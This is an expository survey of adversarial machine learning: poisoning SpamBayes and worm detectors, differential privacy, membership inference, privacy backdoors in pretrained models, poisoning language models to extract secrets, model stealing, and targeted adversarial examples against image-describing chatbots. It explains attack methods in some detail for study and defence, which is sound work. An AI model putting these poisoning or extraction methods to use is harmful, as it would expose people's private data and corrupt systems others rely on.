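Barreno and colleagues suggested randomising the decision boundary because a small movement of it is more likely to disrupt a targeted attack than an indiscriminate one. Their analysis of the toy sphere detector makes it possible to put numbers on this. The detector retrains on all the points it has accepted, so the attacker repeatedly places points on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the intrusion that the attacker wants accepted. Each retraining moves the sphere a little further that way. If the detector starts with *N* ordinary training points and all later points come from the attacker, the number of attack points *M* must satisfy

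```
M ≥ N · (e^D − 1)
```

where *D* is the distance that the sphere has to move, measured in radii. With 1,000 ordinary points, moving the sphere by one radius takes at least 1,719 attack points, while moving it by a fifth of a radius takes at least 222. A targeted attacker whose chosen intrusion is far away has to pay the higher price. An attacker with several possible intrusions can choose the nearest.

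If the defender then moves the sphere a tenth of a radius away from the chosen intrusion, the targeted attacker's minimum rises from 1,719 to 2,005. An indiscriminate attacker with intrusions on different sides of the sphere may hardly be affected, because moving the sphere away from one intrusion brings it closer to another. But if all the intrusions lie close together, the same movement can block them all.

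A targeted attacker can allow a margin for error. A spammer who needs 100 good words can add 200, so that a slight change in the threshold makes no difference. Lowd and Meek doubted that randomizing the filter's answers would stop a spammer from finding good words, since the spammer could repeat each test and average the results. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged that randomness makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs, and they left open the question of how much to use.

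## Availability violations: blocking legitimate inputs

A good-word attack adds words common in legitimate mail to a spam message so that the filter lets it through. If the filter later retrains on that message, correctly labelled as spam, it becomes more likely to block legitimate mail containing those words. For a spammer this is a side effect, but it can also be an attacker's sole purpose.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, attacked a naive Bayes filter using a collection of 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages. They added about 100 words to every spam, drawn at random from the 1,000 most common English words. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 85% to 67%, and the number of legitimate emails blocked rose from roughly 87 to roughly 235. The filter also caught every spam, having missed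 two before.

Filter developers knew about the problem early. A slide from SpamAssassin (2004), a widely used open-source filter, lists this as an attack that works if users train on the spam. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, called attempts to get spam delivered "type I" attacks and attempts to cause false positives "type II". These types correspond to integrity and availability violations, and the article came out a month before the first Berkeley paper.

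### How SpamBayes scores a message

Nelson and colleagues built the best-documented attacks of this kind, against SpamBayes. The filter starts from the raw token score *s* / (*s* + *h*), written P_S(w) below, where *s* and *h* are again the shares of spam and of legitimate training mail that contain the token. The smoothed score that it actually uses is

```
f(w) = (strength · prior + N(w) · P_S(w)) / (strength + N(w))
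```

*N(w)* is the number of training messages that contain the token *w*. The prior is the score the filter gives a token it has never seen, and the strength is how many messages' worth of evidence the prior counts for.

To score a whole message, SpamBayes takes the tokens whose scores lie furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, and ignores any token that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. If *n* tokens remain, it computes

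```
H = 1 − χ²(−2 · sum of log f(w))
S = 1 − χ²(−2 · sum of log(1 − f(w)))
message score = (1 + H − S) / 2
```

where χ² is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom. *H* is close to 1 when the token scores are high, and *S* is close to 1 when they are low. The message score therefore approaches 1 for obvious spam and 0 for obviously legitimate mail, and it stays near the middle when the evidence conflicts. Scores up to 0.15 mean legitimate, scores above 0.9 mean spam, and the rest are "unsure".

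Suppose the training set has 5,000 spams and 5,000 legitimate messages, the prior is 0.5 and the strength is 1. An attacker then gets 101 emails into the training set, all labelled as spam, and each contains both of the following words:

| | Rare word: in 5 legitimate messages and no spam | Common word: in 2,500 legitimate messages and 1,000 spams |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the attack | 0.08 | 0.29 |
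| Score after 101 attack emails | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Attack emails needed to bring the score to 0.5 | about 5 | 3,000 |

Only five messages stood behind the rare word's good reputation, so 101 new ones swamp them. The common word has 3,500 messages behind its score and hardly moves. The selection rule helps the attacker too, because a token at 0.95 is further from 0.5 than one at 0.30 and has a better claim to one of the 150 places. Legitimate mail is full of rare words, such as surnames, product names and the jargon of somebody's job. (Stern and colleagues could do damage with common words only because they poisoned all of the spam. Each word on their list ended up in about a tenth of it.)

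Whether the attack blocks a legitimate email depends on how many of the email's words the attack emails contained. With the same numbers, suppose a legitimate email has 20 rare words like the one in the table and no others that SpamBayes counts. If the attack emails contained 5 of the 20, the message scores about 0.10 and still reaches the inbox. With 10 it scores 0.55, which is "unsure", and with 15 it scores 0.98 and goes to the spam folder.

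### The dictionary attack

In the dictionary attack, an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail fills each attack email with a complete word list. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers, and that the victim always trains the filter on the attack emails as spam. They tested one version with the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary and another with the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. They also simulated an ideal attack that includes every token the filter could encounter.

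They started from 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the enlarged training set, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues later gave a fuller breakdown for smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% contamination:

| Words in the attack emails | Legitimate mail marked as spam | Legitimate mail marked "unsure" | Spam marked as spam |
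|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 2.5% | 80% |
| Aspell dictionary | 12% | 23% | 98% |
| Usenet list | 24% | 29% | 99% |
| Every possible token | 83% | 12% | 100% |

The Usenet list is shorter than the dictionary but did about twice as much harm by the first measure. The two lists share around 61,000 words, and the Usenet list's other words include the slang and common misspellings that people use in real emails.

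The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it was, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledged. When the attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the clean mail in the Usenet version, and 7 times as many in the Aspell version. This implies that an ordinary email had fewer than 300 tokens and that each attack email was more than 300 times as long. A filter that checked message length could easily spot it. The attacker could split the word list over many shorter emails, but each word would then appear in fewer of them, and its score would move less because the score depends on how many emails contain the word.

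### The focused attack

The focused attack targets one legitimate message that the attacker expects the victim to receive. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants the victim's spam filter to block a rival's bid. The contractor sends the victim spam that mentions the rival company, its products and its employees. After the filter is next retrained, it treats those names as signs of spam.

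In the main experiment, the researchers chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and sent 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000 messages. (That is 6% of the original inbox, although the paper prints 16%.) They varied the probability that the attacker guesses each word of the target correctly. When that probability was 30%, the attack changed the label of 60% of the targets.

How strong the attack is with fewer emails depends on which text one reads. The 2008 paper reports that 100 attack emails against 5,000 messages, with half the words guessed, led to misclassification 32% of the time. Barreno reran the experiments for his thesis, with 200 attacks in place of 20, and found that the same proportion of attack emails succeeded nearly every time. Neither text explains the gap. The 2010 article sides with the thesis. It reports these results for 1% contamination of an inbox of about 1,000 messages:

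| Share of the target's words guessed | Target marked as spam | Target marked "unsure" | Target still delivered as legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| 30% | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| 50% | 23% | 71% | 6% |
| 90% | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| 100% | 86% | 14% | 0% |

A contractor with a rough idea of the bid can usually get it marked "unsure", but needs to know most of the wording to be confident of getting it marked as spam. An "unsure" label may not be enough to block the bid, because some mail programs leave such messages in the victim's inbox.

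Wrong guesses weaken the attack very little. The words in the attack emails rise sharply in score, while the words that the attacker missed fall only slightly, because every extra spam without a given word lowers the share of spam that contains it. Graham-Cumming had already used this dilution for the opposite aim, to get spam through a filter. He trained a naive Bayes filter on 341,700 spams, each with a body consisting of a single random eight-letter string. The scores of genuine spam words sank, and 101 of 3,417 real spams got through. He called the method impractical, which seems fair because it took more than 3,000 emails for each spam delivered.

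### What the attacker knows

Nelson and colleagues derived both attacks from a single optimisation problem. Let *a* be the set of words in the attack email and *m* the next legitimate message. The attacker doesn't know *m* but has some idea of it, expressed as a probability *p* for each word that might appear. The attacker then wants to

```
choose a to maximise the average of I_a(m), with m drawn from p
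```

where *I_a(m)* is the message score that SpamBayes gives *m* after training on *a*. Two properties of the filter make this easy to solve. Adding one word to the attack email leaves the scores of all other words unchanged, and raising any word's score can never lower the message score. Another word in the attack email therefore never hurts, and the attacker should include every word that might turn up in *m*.

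An attacker who knows nothing about the words in *m* has to treat all words alike, so the best attack email contains all of them. This is the dictionary attack. An attacker who knows *m* exactly can set *p* to 1 for its words and 0 for the rest. The full dictionary would still be optimal, but the focused attack uses only the words of *m*, which work just as well in a far shorter email. The Usenet list falls between the two because it reflects rough knowledge of how people write. Nelson and colleagues left open how to find the best attack email of a limited length.

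This derivation sorts attackers by knowledge, whereas the specificity axis sorts them by aim. The two usually go together, but not always. A contractor who wants to stop one bid but can't guess any of its wording could still send the dictionary. The aim would still be targeted, but the victim would also lose much of their other mail and would probably notice.

### Checking messages before training on them

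The difference in breadth matters greatly for defence. Nelson and colleagues proposed a test called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Before the filter trains on a new message, the test trains small trial filters with and without it and compares their accuracy on known mail. If the message lowers accuracy too much, the filter doesn't train on it.

In the first experiment, the trial filters learned from 20 messages and classified 50 others. Every dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages they delivered correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between the two caught all the dictionary emails and nothing else. It did not catch focused attacks, because they target a message that hasn't arrived yet and may look nothing like the 50 in the test. In the 2010 experiments, RONI rejected only 7% of the focused attack emails when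 the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. In that second case, SpamBayes still marked 66% of the targets as spam.

RONI made training about a hundred times slower in an unoptimised implementation, and it threw out about 3% of ordinary messages. Barreno and colleagues worried that it might also reject a new kind of spam just because it was new, and so slow learning.

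A second defence adjusted the two thresholds and left the training data unchanged. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the order of the scores may stay the same even when the scores are wrong. With adjusted thresholds, SpamBayes no longer marked any legitimate mail as spam. But it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even at 1% contamination, so the filter was still of little use.

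The paper reached the SpamBayes mailing list within weeks. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008), a SpamAssassin developer who wrote the 2004 report with two others, wondered how big the attack emails had to be and suggested that limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message might help. Such a limit would target the dictionary attack's reliance on emails with many tokens, but it would do little against a focused attack, which needs only the words of one email. Mason also thought RONI might be worth implementing against "the less targeted form". Van Gasse (2008), replying in the same thread, said that he already did something like RONI by intuition the few times he trained a filter by hand.

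### Worm detectors that block innocent traffic

Two attacks from 2006 make worm detectors block legitimate traffic, much as the SpamBayes attacks make a spam filter block legitimate email. One is the correlated outlier attack, which Newsome and colleagues designed against Polygraph's Bayes learner. For each string in a network request that is more common in worms than in innocent traffic, this learner divides the share of worm samples that contain the string by the share of innocent traffic that does. It multiplies these ratios and blocks the request if the product is above a threshold. Because the learner ignores all other strings, adding innocent-looking ones can't lower a request's score, so good-word attacks fail. The correlated outlier attack works by raising the scores of innocent traffic.

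Suppose ten harmless strings occur together in 5% of innocent requests, perhaps because they belong to one type of request. The attacker puts three of the ten, chosen at random, into each copy of the worm. Each string then appears in 30% of worm samples and contributes a factor of 0.30 / 0.05 = 6. Suppose also that the strings the worm needs occur in one innocent request in 100,000, so they contribute a factor of 100,000.

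```
worm:               6³ · 100,000 = 21.6 million
innocent request:   6¹⁰ ≈ 60.5 million
```

The innocent requests now score higher than the worm itself, so any threshold that stops the worm also blocks 5% of legitimate traffic. Raising the threshold enough to spare that traffic lets every copy of the worm through. Collecting more samples doesn't help, and careful labelling doesn't either, as with the red herrings.

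Polygraph sets the threshold according to the false positive rate its operator will accept. If the operator in this example accepts 1%, the detector misses every worm, which is an integrity violation. If the operator accepts 10%, the detector blocks the innocent requests, which is an availability violation. The attack is the same in both cases. Newsome and colleagues counted either result as a win for the attacker and expected most sites to prefer missing the worms. They also noted that an attacker could choose strings that block one particular kind of request, making the attack a very targeted denial of service.

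The attacker can't see the traffic, and so has to guess which strings occur in the right proportion of it. Newsome and colleagues calculated that the attacker has a lot of room for error. Nelson and colleagues objected that Newsome and colleagues had not tried the attack on a real system.

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes the other attack. It targets Autograph, a system that detects computers behaving as if infected by a worm and derives blocking rules from the traffic they send. As Barreno and colleagues describe it, the attacker first scans the network from a machine under the attacker's control, because Autograph treats scanning as a sign of infection. The machine then sends packets that imitate legitimate requests to some service. Autograph classifies such packets as part of a worm and blocks them, along with everyone else's requests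 to that service.

In this case Autograph wrongly labels harmless packets as worm traffic. A possible remedy is to test each new rule against a store of normal traffic and discard the rule if it would block too much. Chung and Mok (2007) argued that this does not solve the problem if normal traffic has certain features that are common in practice, and they presented two further versions of the attack that get past such a check.

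### Blocking good mail to get spam delivered

All these attacks count, or can count, as availability violations because of the errors they cause, though the attacker may have a different goal. For example, Nelson and colleagues introduced the dictionary attack as a way to drive the victim to switch off the filter, so that spam would be seen.

Until the user gives up on the filter, the attack works against the spammer. In the 2010 experiments, the share of spam that SpamBayes caught rose from 80% to between 98% and 100%, because spam also contains dictionary words. When the user does give up, every other spammer benefits as well. Stern and colleagues had described a related difficulty in 2004. Their version required all the large spam senders to take part, but any sender who left out the extra words would get more mail delivered than the rest, which they compared to a prisoner's dilemma. They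 also expected the attack to be slow against filters that had already trained on a lot of clean mail.

Mason said in 2008 that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since that report. This is one developer's impression, and he could easily have overlooked a few poisoned messages among millions of spams. Still, his observation is what one would expect if the profit from an attack is delayed and shared with competitors.

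The contractor in the focused attack wants the filter to block a rival's bid, and only the contractor benefits when it does. Unlike the dictionary attack, which succeeds when the victim loses patience with the filter, this attack requires the victim to keep trusting it, because a victim who switches it off will receive the bid. Barreno and colleagues similarly observed that users who notice a system's failures may abandon it, but that the risks can be greater if they don't notice. Both attacks are availability violations because the security violation axis classifies attacks by their immediate effect, which is blocked mail in either case, and not by what the attacker hopes will follow.

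Sometimes even the immediate effect of an attack depends on how the victim reacts. Newsome and colleagues suggested that a spammer could fill advertisements with phrases from a job offer. If the recipient marks these messages as spam, the filter may later block a real offer. A careful recipient might foresee this and leave them unmarked, but then the filter would not learn to block the advertisements.

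## Privacy as the third violation

The attacks on SpamBayes and Polygraph all succeed by causing errors. In 2011 Huang and colleagues added a third kind of security violation, the privacy violation, which need not cause errors. In this kind, the adversary "obtains information from the learner, compromising the secrecy or privacy of the system's users". They specify in their commentary that the attacker uses the filter's responses to infer confidential information used to train it.

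They call privacy violations "qualitatively different" from the other two and give them a separate section, but they don't say what the difference is. SpamBayes can illustrate the difference. Suppose a company trains one filter on everybody's mail, with the prior at 0.5 and the strength at 1, and an employee wants to know whether colleagues have been discussing a takeover with the code name "Heronsgate". The employee sends a test email containing only that word and looks up its score. Leaving aside the tokens that SpamBayes takes from the headers, the score is 0.5 if no training email contains the word and 0.25 if one legitimate email does. The employee has learned something about other people's mail, even though the filter may be sorting all the real mail correctly.

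The cost function *C(x, f(x), y)* can't express this harm, because it doesn't include what the training data contained or what the attacker learned. Assigning a cost to correct predictions doesn't help, because the same score for the same message might expose a secret at one company and reveal nothing at another. The 2011 version of the game has the same gap, since it ends by comparing the classifier's predictions with the true labels. Scoring a privacy attack requires comparing the attacker's guess about the data with the truth.

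### Differential privacy

Huang and colleagues measure privacy with a definition that the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proposed in 2006. A mechanism *M* takes a database, in which each row might be one person's record, and releases something computed from it, such as an average or a trained classifier. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one row. The mechanism has to involve some randomness, and it is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring databases *D1* and *D2* and every possible response *t*,

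```
log( Pr(M(D1) = t) / Pr(M(D2) = t) ) ≤ ε
```

At ε = 0.1, no response is more than about 1.105 times likelier on one database than on its neighbour, because e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a certain patient tested positive or negative. After one response, the attacker's confidence in either answer can rise to at most 1.105 / (1.105 + 1), or about 52.5%. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows:

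| ε | Largest possible ratio | Highest confidence after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

The most common way to meet the definition is to add random noise to the true answer. The noise must be larger when one record can change the answer a lot or when ε is small. Huang and colleagues had themselves developed a method for support vector machines, a type of classifier, that adds noise to the learned weights.

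Barreno and colleagues had suggested a randomised boundary as a defence against integrity or availability attacks. Huang and colleagues wrote that few positive results were known for randomness against such attacks, whereas randomness has been proved to protect privacy.

### An attacker who knows every record but one

The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows almost everything. Huang and colleagues imagine one who has unlimited computing power, knows how the mechanism works except for its random draws, and knows all the rows but the last. This attacker can try brute force:

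1. For each value the last row might have, simulate the mechanism on the completed database and work out how often it would give each response.
2. Query the real mechanism repeatedly to estimate how often it gives each response.
3. Choose the value whose simulated responses are most like the real ones.

Suppose the database holds the test results of 1,000 patients and the mechanism releases the number of positives. Without noise, an attacker who knows that 412 of the other 999 patients tested positive can learn the last patient's result from one response. If the mechanism returns 413, that patient is positive. To achieve ε = 0.1, the mechanism can add noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10, which has a standard deviation of about 14. The attacker must then work out whether the noisy responses are centred on 412 or 413. After 30 queries, the average response is still typically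 off by about 2.6, so the attacker usually can't detect a difference of 1.

After 2,000 queries, the average would be off by only about 0.3, and the attack would probably succeed. Huang and colleagues therefore claim protection only if the number of queries grows more slowly than the database. This limit matters less when the mechanism's response is a whole trained classifier, as in their method. The mechanism adds its noise once, so querying the released classifier any number of times reveals nothing beyond the noisy weights.

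In the causative version of the attack, the adversary knows the other 999 rows and can also write them. This gains nothing in the counting example, because the last patient still changes the total by at most 1. The definition also protects more complicated learners, where some choices of rows might make the last one unusually influential. It covers every pair of neighbouring databases, including any that an attacker could construct, so a mechanism that satisfies it must already have enough noise for the worst case.

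This protective noise makes the released answers less accurate, and Huang and colleagues cite proofs that full accuracy and strong privacy are incompatible. One proof, by Dinur and Nissim, concerns a database of *n* yes-or-no entries that answers questions about how many entries in a given subset are "yes". If the noise grows more slowly than √*n*, an attacker can reconstruct almost the whole database.

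### One person's record or any record

The 2011 paper hardly applies the specificity axis to privacy. Its commentary distinguishes targeted from indiscriminate attacks by whose inputs the classifier gets wrong, which doesn't work for a privacy attack that causes no errors. The natural equivalent is to distinguish them by whose data the attacker wants. A targeted attacker wants to learn about one person, while an indiscriminate attacker will take any record that can be extracted.

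The simplest targeted privacy violation is finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be sensitive, since taking part in a medical trial may reveal a diagnosis. Shokri and colleagues introduced an attack of this kind, called membership inference, in a paper circulated in 2016 and published in 2017. As Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explain in their survey *SoK*, the attack exploits differences between how a model responds to examples it was trained on and how it responds to others. To learn what these differences look like, the attacker trains "shadow models" with the same technique as the target model.

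Researchers usually report the share of members an attack correctly identifies while wrongly naming only a small share of non-members, often 0.1%. They call the wrong guesses "false positives", but here the term refers to the attacker's errors, not to blocked email. The strict limit matters because an attack that does slightly better than chance on everybody may not identify anyone as a member with confidence.

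### Planted data that exposes other people's records

Huang and colleagues also predicted that an attacker who controls some of the training examples might manipulate a learner into revealing information about the others. They didn't demonstrate this on a real learner, but Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) did in *Truth Serum*. They framed the attack as a game in which the attacker adds data to the training set, queries the trained model, and wins by correctly guessing which record from a known list is the secret one.

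The first version of the attack works perfectly on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by majority vote among the *k* most similar training examples. For example, with *k* = 5 and a target photo correctly labelled "cat", the attacker plants four exact copies, two labelled "cat" and two labelled "dog", and one very slightly altered copy labelled "dog". If the real photo is in the training data, the five closest examples are the photo and its four exact copies, and "cat" wins by three votes to two. If it is not, the altered copy gets the fifth vote and "dog" wins. The attacker can therefore find out whether the photo was in the data by asking the classifier to label it.

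Planting mislabelled copies of the target also works on neural networks, although they don't have such a clean tie to break. The copies train the model to give the wrong label, so one correctly labelled example noticeably raises its confidence in the right one. Correctly labelled copies would be useless, because the model would then recognise the target whether or not it had trained on the original. For one picture of a ship, with no copies planted, models' confidence in the right label was between 99.99% and 100% if they had trained on the picture and between 99.98% and 100% if they had not. With 16 mislabelled copies, it was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models trained on the original and between 0% and 2.4% for the others, so any confidence above 2.4% showed that the model had trained on the original.

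The main results are as follows. The first three rows give the share of correct identifications when the attacker is wrong about 0.1% of the other cases:

| What the attacker wants to know | What the attacker plants | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one chosen photo was in the training data | 8 mislabelled copies | 7% | 59% |
| Which of another party's photos were in the training data | Half of all the training data | 9% | 16% |
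| A chosen person's gender in a survey | 16 mislabelled records | 1% | 30% |
| A six-digit number in a language model's training text | 64 passages | 9,018 guesses | 230 guesses |

The last result also requires the attacker to choose the text just before the number. An attacker who can only plant passages cuts the guesswork by a factor of about 3.5.

These experiments confirm the 2011 prediction. They also show that eight images are enough to expose one chosen photo, while an attacker who wants to expose everyone's photos gains much less from controlling half the data. The untargeted attack suits cases such as two hospitals training a model together, where one could supply half the records.

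The targeted attack is most useful against people whose records seem safest. Unusual records are already easy to identify, and poisoning changed little for the 5% of photos that were already most exposed. For the 5% that were best protected, adding four mislabelled copies of each photo raised the share identified from 0.1% to 43%. The model's error rate would give little warning of the attack. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked 250 photos at once, with up to 4,000 mislabelled images, the model's accuracy fell only from 92% to 88%.

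Tramèr and colleagues argue that differentially private training would prevent the attack, because it limits the influence of any one record in any dataset, even a poisoned one. They tested a simpler defence that caps how much any one example can add to the training loss. A moderate cap made the targeted attack much weaker but had no effect on the untargeted one.

### Pretrained models that store what they learn from

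Many developers download a model that somebody else has trained and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Two papers from 2024, both called *Privacy Backdoors*, put the attacker at the start of this process. The attacker tampers with the model before publishing it and plants nothing in the victim's data. (In most writing on machine learning, a backdoor is behaviour that an attacker sets off later with a chosen trigger, so these papers use the word loosely.)

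The attack by Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, relies on a simple property of neural networks. A unit in the network computes *w* · *x* + *b* from an input *x* and outputs zero if the result is negative. If one training step on *x* changes the unit, then

```
change in w = −η · g · x
change in b = −η · g
```

where η is the size of the step and *g* measures how the loss depends on the unit's output. Dividing the first change by the second gives *x* itself. The attacker knows the original values of *w* and *b*, and so can read the victim's training example from the fine-tuned model.

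Later training steps would normally overwrite the example, so Feng and Tramèr designed the unit to work only once. A very large weight connects it to the model's output, so the first input that activates it almost always gets a wrong label. The resulting correction switches the unit off for the rest of training. They reconstructed dozens of examples from image and text models, including recognisable photos and nearly perfect sentences. The attack is indiscriminate because each unit stores whichever input first activates it.

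Feng and Tramèr also built a targeted version of the attack that activates only on one chosen input and so reveals with certainty whether that input was in the training data. With this version, differentially private training leaked nearly as much as the theory allows. Practitioners had sometimes accepted ε above 8, assuming that real attacks would fall far short of the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr consider such values unsafe if the pretrained model comes from a source that can't be trusted.

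Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, assume an attacker who publishes a model and can then only query the version a victim has fine-tuned. Before publishing an image model, the attacker trains it to do badly on a set of target images. Fine-tuning then repairs its performance mainly on the targets in the victim's data (the members), which lets the attacker identify them. With 1% of non-members wrongly identified as members, the share of members identified rose from 18.8% to 50.3% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. For language models, the researchers instead made the model memorise the targets first, since fine-tuning tends to erase any that the victim's data doesn't repeat. On hospital records, the share rose from 2.4% to 93.3%.

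### Extracting text from language models

Language models can also reproduce their training data word for word. In the standard test, described in *Extracting books from production language models*, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and count a success if it produces the other 50 exactly. According to research summarised in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), models memorise more when they are larger, when a text occurs more often in the training data, and when the prompt contains more of the text.

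The standard test suits a targeted attacker who already has part of the text, but an indiscriminate attacker can work without that text. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) used inputs that make a model very uncertain about what comes next, which makes it more likely to emit memorised text. With no knowledge of the training data, they reached a verbatim extraction rate of up to 22.2% on Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023.

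Extraction is not always a privacy violation in the 2011 sense. *RECAP* (2025) recovers chosen copyrighted texts, and its output averaged 0.46 across four families of models on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1. This matters to authors and publishers, but a passage from a published novel usually reveals no user's secrets.

A model can reproduce a text without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that if the prompt contains the text, capable models repeat it about equally often whether or not they trained on it. Researchers therefore need to compare training texts with similar texts that the model wasn't trained on.

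Two studies from 2026 combine extraction with poisoning. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, consider a company that fine-tunes a model on questions and answers from the public. The attacker contributes ordinary examples, plus extra ones that pair a request such as "Please provide a question about math/linear algebra/matrices" with one of the attacker's own questions as the answer. This teaches the model to answer such requests with questions from its training data. Once the model is released, the attacker asks it for questions on about 400 topics, many times each.

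Planting 50 examples among 5,040 genuine ones raised the share of other people's questions that Qwen2.5-14B reproduced almost word for word from 2.38% to 8.84% on one dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on another dataset, the share rose from 1.90% to 5.85%. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model reproduced only 0.04% of the questions, so few of the matches can be coincidences or memories from earlier training. The effect varied a lot, and in one case 100 planted examples raised the rate only from 1.19% to 1.28%. The best filter tested caught 39% of the planted examples.

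This poisoning mainly helps an attacker who wants as many training questions as possible, perhaps to rebuild a valuable dataset. An attacker who needs only one question, no matter which, hardly needs it, since the clean model already leaks some. These percentages also slightly overstate what an attacker could achieve, because the researchers could check the output against the real training questions, while an attacker would have to work out which of tens of thousands of generated questions were genuine.

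The attack in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan et al., 2026) is targeted. For example, the training data might contain a sentence giving Alice's social security number. The attacker knows the form of the sentence but not the number, and plants copies with random numbers. Each copy begins with a few tokens chosen so that ordinary training on it makes the model less likely to give that wrong number when the tokens are absent. The real number is then the only likely completion.

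In a test on the small model GPT-2, 100 planted sentences raised the probability of the correct nine-digit number from 0.003 to 0.44. Using 500 or 1,000 sentences made the attack weaker because it pushed the model too far. The researchers also attacked 100 secrets at once and counted a secret as recoverable if the model gave it a probability above 10%, enough for ten attempts to produce it about 65% of the time. At most 15% of the secrets were recoverable from clean models. For poisoned language models, the paper reports a best result of 86% in its introduction but up to 100% in its results section.

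Differentially private training stopped the models from generating the secrets. But Al Mamun and colleagues report that an attacker who can see the loss for each candidate number could still identify the correct one when the noise was low enough to keep the model useful.

### The secrecy of the model

An attacker may want the model rather than the data. A company might spend a fortune on training a model and sell access to it, and a customer might then try to copy it. Papernot and colleagues describe an attack by Tramèr and others that does this by solving equations. Take a logistic regression model, which gives an input *x* the probability *p* according to

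```
log(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b
```

Each query yields one equation in the unknown weights *w* and the constant *b*. A model with 100 features has 101 unknowns, so 101 well-chosen queries recover the model exactly. The attack depends on the probabilities and scales badly if the model returns only labels.

The 2011 definition covers this case poorly. The attacker certainly obtains information from the learner, but the loss falls on the model's owner, while the definition speaks of the system's users. (Huang and colleagues do mention attackers who probe a detector to learn about the detector itself, but they do so under the influence axis.)

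Papernot and colleagues brought back confidentiality, the member of the classic triad that the Berkeley group had left out, and defined it to cover both the model and its training data. They kept privacy as a fourth goal beside the triad. In the 2018 version of *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues explain that the difference between confidentiality and privacy depends on who trusts whom. An owner who doesn't trust the customers wants to keep the model confidential. Patients who don't trust the owner want to keep their data confidential from the owner, and they also want privacy from other people who use the model. (Some data owners go further and alter their data to degrade any model trained on it.)

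Both versions of the survey treat privacy during training as ordinary access control, which depends on who can get into the computers that hold the data. They leave out the attack Huang and colleagues had predicted, in which someone with no access to other people's records adds a few of their own to the training data and reads the results from the finished model.

Stealing a model and exposing its training data are different aims, but the first can lead to the second. Feng and Tramèr's storage units keep training examples in the model's weights, so an attacker who recovers the weights also recovers the examples. On a small image model, they recovered the weights with fewer than 10,000 queries and reconstructed one of the victim's pictures.

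## Targeted misclassification and the two meanings of "targeted"

The Berkeley group called an attack targeted if it was aimed at a particular input, such as a rival's bid. Around 2014, researchers began to attack neural networks that sort images into ten or even a thousand classes, and in that work a "targeted" attack came to mean one that tries to produce a particular wrong label. Both meanings are still in use.

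### Any wrong label or a chosen one

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained model gets it wrong. In an early case, a neural network labelled a slightly altered picture of a vehicle as an ostrich. Let *x* be the original input, *y* its true label and *x'* the altered version. The attacker may change the input by at most *d_max*, and wants one of two things:

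```
untargeted:   f(x') ≠ y
targeted:     f(x') = t,   for a chosen label t ≠ y
```

With ten classes, the untargeted attacker has nine ways to succeed and never needs a larger change than the easiest of the nine targeted attacks. Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, write the goals in terms of the score that a classifier gives each class. The attacker tries to make one of these differences as large as possible:

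```
untargeted:   highest score of any wrong class − score of y
targeted:     score of t − highest score of any other class
```

Suppose a classifier gives a stop sign a score of 6 for "stop", 5 for "give way" and 1 for "speed limit 80". An attacker who will accept any wrong label has to close a gap of 1, while one who wants "speed limit 80" has to close a gap of 5.

*SGHA-Attack* (2026) gives success rates for both goals against models that describe images. The simplest version of the attack made UniDiffuser give a wrong description 91.1% of the time, but the description the attacker wanted only 48.2% of the time. For LLaVA, the rates were 67.7% and 27.6%. With the full version, the rates for LLaVA were nearly equal, at 99.6% and 96.4%.

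The success rate of targeted attacks still varies widely between models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), it stayed around 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision but exceeded 45% for Granite-Vision-3.2-2B when larger changes were allowed. Commercial models are vulnerable too. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog, but a few chosen examples can't show how often the attack works.

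### How the label took over the word

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, listed four goals for an attacker who controls a trained network's inputs:

1. Confidence reduction: make the network less sure of its answer.
2. Misclassification: get any wrong label.
3. Targeted misclassification: produce some input that gets a chosen label.
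4. Source/target misclassification: make a given input get a chosen label.

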